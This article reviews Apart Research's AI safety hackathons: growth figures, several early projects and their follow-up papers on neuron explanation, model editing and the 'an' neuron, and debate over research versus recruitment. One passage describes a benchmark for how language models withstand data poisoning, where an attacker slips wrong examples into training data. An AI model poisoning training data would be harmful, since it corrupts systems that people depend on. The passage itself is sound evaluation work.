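The participant totals are probably not comparable with the 15 or 34 people at the first jams. They amount to about ten participants per report, whereas teams in 2022 averaged about three people. Either most participants now submit nothing, or the total includes people who only signed up. The number of reports is a safer measure of growth. Apart counted 485 over 45 hackathons, or about 11 per event, the same as in December 2022. Some events were much larger than this average, however. Teams at the 2026 hackathon that included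 Bogotá submitted 216 projects, nearly half as many as Apart had counted in its first three years.

Local sites have grown with the events. Going by the locations that teams gave, the 17 host cities produced up to 129 of those 216 projects, or 60%. Physical sites produced almost the same share in January 2023, with eight out of 14 projects. But New Delhi alone had 21 projects in 2026, more than the whole January 2023 jam.

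## What the teams produced and what came of it

The first four jams produced 58 projects: 7 on language models, 25 on interpretability, 11 on AI testing and 15 on mechanistic interpretability. At least two, both from the November 2022 jam, grew into research papers. The models the teams studied are long out of date, so the projects are now best judged by whether their methods were sound and by what later researchers found on similar questions.

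### Three experiments that needed another comparison

At the first jam, Sabrina Zaki, Luke Ring and Aleks Baskakovs tested whether asking a model to be pleasant makes it less truthful. One version of their prompt described an assistant that is always truthful and corrects false statements. Two other versions added that the assistant is very agreeable or very friendly. The team brought up falsehoods such as "Eggs are vegan" in cheerful conversation, sometimes adding "That's so cool!" GPT-3 was more truthful when the prompt didn't also ask it to be agreeable or friendly.

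Every statement in the test was false, so a model that contradicted everything would have got a perfect score. The longer prompts also contained an extra instruction, and any extra instruction might have weakened the one about truth. The team could have checked this by adding a neutral trait, such as formality.

A much larger study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), later included a similar comparison. The researchers trained five models to sound warmer. The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average, and 11 points more often when users stated a false belief. Two of the models were also trained to sound cold, and these versions did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone does not explain the errors. When the researchers asked for warmth in the prompt, as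 the jam team had, the effect was similar but smaller and less consistent. The jam team's result pointed in the right direction, but their weekend experiment could not have established the effect. *Nature* published the study in 2026, and the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) summarises it for general readers.

Richard Annilo and three teammates worked on hindsight neglect, a task in which a model judges whether somebody was right to take a bet. Taking a gamble with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5 is a bad decision, even for a person who happens to win. The prompt starts with solved examples in which the good decisions also turned out well, so a model can copy the pattern, judge by the outcome, and get the last question wrong, because there the outcome is misleading. GPT-3 scored 35%, worse than guessing between yes and no.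 When the team added "Let's think step by step", a phrase other researchers had introduced, accuracy rose to 81%.

A commenter on LessWrong liked the demonstration but wanted two more experiments before calling it surprising. The new phrase interrupts the pattern of the solved examples, and any interruption might help. One experiment would add the phrase to the solved examples as well, and the other would replace it with a random string of characters. If the random string had worked equally well, reasoning in steps would not have been the cause. The weekend experiment left the cause of the improvement open. Few users now need the phrase, because developers train models to write out their reasoning before answering.

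At the AI testing jam, Jan Wehner and three teammates built "This is Fine(-tuning)", a benchmark for how well a language model withstands data poisoning, in which an attacker slips wrong examples into its training data. The benchmark trains a model further on data with varying shares of wrong answers to a task and records how far the model's performance falls. Apart Research reported that the judges gave it an honourable mention but thought it would be hard to extend without building a new benchmark for every task.

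A reader objected that the benchmark measures how fast a model learns and gives slower learners higher scores. A network that always outputs the number 42 would get the top score, because bad data can't change its answer. The reader suggested training each model once on poisoned data and once on good data, then comparing how much it learns from each. That would reward a model for resisting bad data only if it could still learn from good data. The reader doubted that any existing model would do better than the baseline on such a test.

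In another project, from the first jam, Lucas Sato gave a model 30 nonsense arguments, such as "All trees are fish. All fish are horses. Therefore, all trees are horses", and asked whether the reasoning was valid. The model never did well, and its errors changed with the prompt. A hint about the task biased it towards answering "poor reasoning", while solved examples biased it towards "good reasoning". Laura Paulsen found that a model's answers about whether an action was acceptable depended heavily on whether the question invited a yes or a no.

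### Foote's method for explaining neurons

The texts that activate a neuron most strongly, such as those in Neuroscope, can be long, so it is hard to see which words matter. Alex Foote, who worked alone at the November jam, automated the search for those words. The program took the key sentence from such a text and removed words until it found the shortest piece that still activated the neuron. It then used BERT, an older language model, to swap in likely substitutes for each word, and measured the activation again.

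One neuron responded to a snippet of formatting code that links to a figure. Removing the punctuation at the start of the snippet cut the neuron's activation from 2.90 to 0.04, and replacing the figure's identifier with "thumb" cut it to 0.02. Several changes to the end of the snippet left the activation at 2.90.

Nanda loved the project but pointed out an error. Models of this type process text from left to right, so a neuron's activation at a given token (a word or part of a word) depends only on that token and the ones before it. Removing or replacing words after the point of strongest activation was therefore meaningless, which probably explains the identical readings in Foote's example.

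The first paper, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, corrected this five months later. The new program finds the token with the strongest activation and discards the sentences that follow it. It also removes everything before that token, then puts earlier tokens back one at a time until the activation reaches half its original level. Next, it masks each remaining token in turn and calculates its importance:

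importance = 1 − (activation with the token masked ÷ original activation)

For example, if removing a token reduces the activation from 4 to 1, that token has an importance of 0.75. The program combines the important tokens and their substitutes into a graph that shows which words activate the neuron and in what context. The graph also predicts whether the neuron will fire on new text, so researchers can test it.

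A second paper, *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), extended the test from 50 neurons per layer to all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer model. In the first layer, the graphs caught 84% of the tokens on which a neuron fired, and 67% of the firings they predicted were real. In the last layer, these figures fell to 68% and 38%. A simple list of the tokens that had previously activated each neuron caught 81% of the firings in that layer, but only 20% of its predictions were right. The graphs therefore captured something about context, but they described the later layers poorly. The model's design also made its neurons easier to interpret than usual, and the test used only the texts that activated each neuron most.

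Apart then built a website that lets people search the graphs and compare them with other explanations of the same neurons. When Garde, Kran and Barez described the site in *DeepDecipher* (2023), it supported 25 models but had Foote's graphs for only one of them. They had also done little testing of how useful it was in practice.

### The Louvre in Rome

Model editing changes a fact that a language model has learned, without retraining the whole model. At the same jam, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and two teammates examined an editing technique, ROME. They edited a model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. The edited model did not place the Louvre in Italy, although that follows from the edit. The edit also affected unrelated sentences. Given "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", the model continued with "Rome".

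The team named such edits "loud facts". ROME's developers missed the problem because the sentences they used to test for side effects didn't mention the edited subject. The team proposed a harder test and predicted it would reveal the leak. Nanda called this a clever minimal example of a hole in the existing measurements, though he thought ROME's tests were better than those in other papers.

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, built the test and confirmed the prediction. They took an existing benchmark of 21,919 false statements and put the edited fact in front of each test sentence. The score is the share of test sentences for which the model still rates the correct answer as more likely than the one from the edit. For GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the results were:

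| Editing method | Original test | With the edited fact in front |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |

The unedited model also lost 20 points, so the added sentence is misleading by itself. The model edited with ROME lost 46 points, and the original test had missed this large extra drop of 26 points. The researchers found the same pattern in two smaller models.

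They also added a measure that covers every word the model might output next. An edit that makes "Rome" more likely may also make "Vatican" more likely, and the original score ignores this. If P(w) is the probability of word w before the edit and P\*(w) its probability afterwards, the new measure is

Σ P(w) log(P(w) ÷ P\*(w))

summed over all words. It is zero if the edit leaves the probabilities unchanged and grows as they move apart.

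The paper's researchers did not follow up the weekend's other finding, about facts that follow from an edit. They had to find the leak by inspecting examples by hand, and they tested neither long conversations nor several edits at once. Researchers still disagree about how to test for side effects. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports that the expected answers to only about a third of the test questions in one popular dataset matched a Llama 3 model's answers before any edit. An edit can therefore be marked down for failing to preserve an answer the model never gave.

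### The neuron that predicts "an"

GPT-2 outputs one token at a time, so it has to choose between "a" and "an" before it outputs the next word. In January 2023 Joseph Miller and Clement Neo looked for the part of GPT-2 Large that makes this choice. They used activation patching, which transfers internal values from one run of a model to another:

1. They gave the model a prompt ending "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", for which it predicted "an", and saved the activations of its parts.
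2. They changed "apple" to "lemon", and the model predicted "a".
3. They ran the lemon prompt again but replaced the activation of one part with the value saved from the apple prompt.
4. They measured how far this moved the prediction back towards "an", then repeated the test for the other parts.

The measure uses the difference between the model's scores for "an" and "a":

recovery = (patched difference − lemon difference) ÷ (apple difference − lemon difference)

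If the difference is 2 for apple and −2 for lemon, a patch that brings it to 0 has recovered 50%. Miller and Neo first patched whole layers and found that layer 31 mattered, then patched its neurons one by one. Neuron 892 recovered 50%, slightly more than the whole layer at 49%, so the other neurons in that layer contributed nothing overall.

In the original entry, *We Discovered An Neuron*, the pair called this neuron largely responsible for predicting "an". Nanda was surprised that patching single neurons worked at all. He found the patching results convincing but the other evidence weaker, and suggested checking the neuron's direct effect on the model's output.

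The extended write-up, Miller and Neo's *We found an neuron in GPT-2* (2023), includes that check. The neuron's output raises the score for "an" more than for any other token. Miller and Neo also ran about ten million tokens of varied text through the model and found that it predicted "an" more often as the neuron's activation rose. The relationship was noisy, which suggests that other parts of the model contribute too. They acknowledged that they still could not fully explain how GPT-2 chooses the right word.

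One reader asked how the team had picked the task, because people who try many small tasks and report only the one that works can easily mistake luck for a discovery. The team replied that it was the first thing they had investigated. Luck is also a less likely explanation because the larger text sample tested the neuron far beyond the apple and lemon prompts.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) went further towards an answer in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, using newer models. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The largest model they examined internally, with 14 billion parameters, represented "accountant" before it output the article. Switching off that representation made "an" less likely, and strengthening it in cases where a model had failed made "an" more likely. The smallest models always predicted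 "a". GPT-2 Large had a similar bias, predicting "an" only 1,500 times in text where the word occurred 12,000 times.

Neuron 892 may therefore be a late step in a process that starts with the noun, but Hanna and Ameisen did not study GPT-2, which may work differently. They also studied features instead of neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so they trained a second network to separate the model's activity into features that ideally respond to one concept each.

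Lo's January project used GPT-3 to describe what the words that activated a neuron had in common. Nanda found some of the descriptions too vague. One neuron, for example, responded specifically to the "1" in "Page: 1" in a particular kind of document. Later in 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write similar descriptions and scored each one by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activity from it, which gives vague descriptions a lower score.

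### How much work came after the weekend

The two November projects needed about six more months to reach the form of their May 2023 papers.

| Project | Weekend report | Paper in May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining neurons | One author, two case studies | Six authors, every neuron in a model, two simpler methods for comparison |
| Side effects of editing | Three authors, a few examples and a proposed test | Five authors, a full benchmark, three models and three editing methods |

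Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues credit the jam with the first versions of their experiments. *Neuron to Graph* does not mention the jam in its acknowledgements, but it has the same lead author as Foote's report and uses the same text shortening and substitutions.

Kran and Fazl Barez, who led Apart together, co-authored both papers. Nanda, who had judged Foote's entry and offered to discuss developing it, co-authored *Neuron to Graph*. The weekend produced the central idea and enough evidence to interest experienced researchers, who then helped with the slower work. Without such people to follow up, a jam would probably have produced fewer papers, or none.

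### Research or recruitment

The Budapest organiser expects most of a jam's impact to come from a few keen participants who go on to study AI safety seriously, not from their projects. On this view, a naive first project is fine as long as the hosts give honest feedback.

Renan Araujo took a similar position when helping to fund Apart Research through Manifund, a website where grantmakers discuss applications in public. Araujo had hosted about 30 people in Brazil for the governance jam. One of them, who had drifted away from AI governance, led a team, received an honorary prize and used the project to get into a research fellowship. Araujo thought the jams' impact came mainly from finding such people and was less sure about the quality of the research. Focusing too much on publishing might therefore be a mistake, although peer review would give teams outside criticism and the prospect of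 a paper would motivate them.

Kran replied that the judges had generally been pleasantly surprised by the quality, given how little time the teams had. He also thought academic publishing was more useful for developing researchers than people recognized, because it sets deadlines and requires a finished product. By his argument, research is part of recruitment, because a newcomer with a paper has learned to complete a project and has something to show an employer.

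The lists of winners offer some support for the recruitment view. Sato, who had tested nonsense arguments at the first jam, was on a winning team in November. Foote won in both November and December. Five of the six people behind a winning November project on the game Connect Four won again in January. Annilo took part in the first jam and helped organise the November one. These people clearly wanted to continue, but some may have been committed to AI safety before they came. Kran said that former participants had found jobs at Apart, at the AI testing group ARC Evals and at Oxford, but that Apart had lacked the capacity to track everyone's career.

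Judges did not always require much of a result. Nanda told the Connect Four team that they did not seem to have made much progress, but he praised their idea and gave them a prize. This makes sense if a jam is meant to find promising people and questions, but it also makes a prize weak evidence that a finding is correct. After the December jam, a reader noticed that one winning project's code repository appeared to be empty.

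### The jams as a filter

Apart later built longer programmes around the hackathons. The Fellowship, which began in 2023, helps teams turn a project into a paper. In late 2024 Apart added the Studio, a shorter stage in which participants develop a hackathon idea into a research proposal. In its November 2025 account, Apart said it deliberately drops people after a hackathon or the Studio.

| Apart's totals, November 2025 | |
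|---|---|
| Hackathon reports | 485 |
| Participants supported in the Studio | 45 |
| Fellows | 105 |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 22 |
| Job placements | 30 |

These totals cover Apart's first three years, so they do not measure the results of the first four jams, which took place before either programme existed. They also do not separate the hackathons' effect from that of the programmes. There was one peer-reviewed publication for every 22 reports, but fellows spent months on their papers. Thirty placements would be a high rate among 105 fellows but a very low one among more than 5,000 hackathon participants. Selection also favours people who are likely to succeed anyway. One former fellow, Luke Marks, estimated that the programme had saved 1.5 to 2 years of career progress, but most of the totals have no such estimate.

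The totals have since grown to more than 1,700 projects and 60 publications, according to Apart Research's *About* page, which does not show how many of the publications passed peer review. The site menu on Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026) page still lists fellowships but no longer lists the Studio. Teams still submit a PDF report and state whether they want to publish.

Larger events make it harder to filter entries fairly. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging eight of the 234 entries at a September 2026 hackathon, with a suggested 20 to 30 minutes for each. Schipper checked the scores for consistency with a script and found that the standard had slipped by three-quarters of a level. If other judges drift as much, a team's chance of further support could depend partly on when a judge reads its report.
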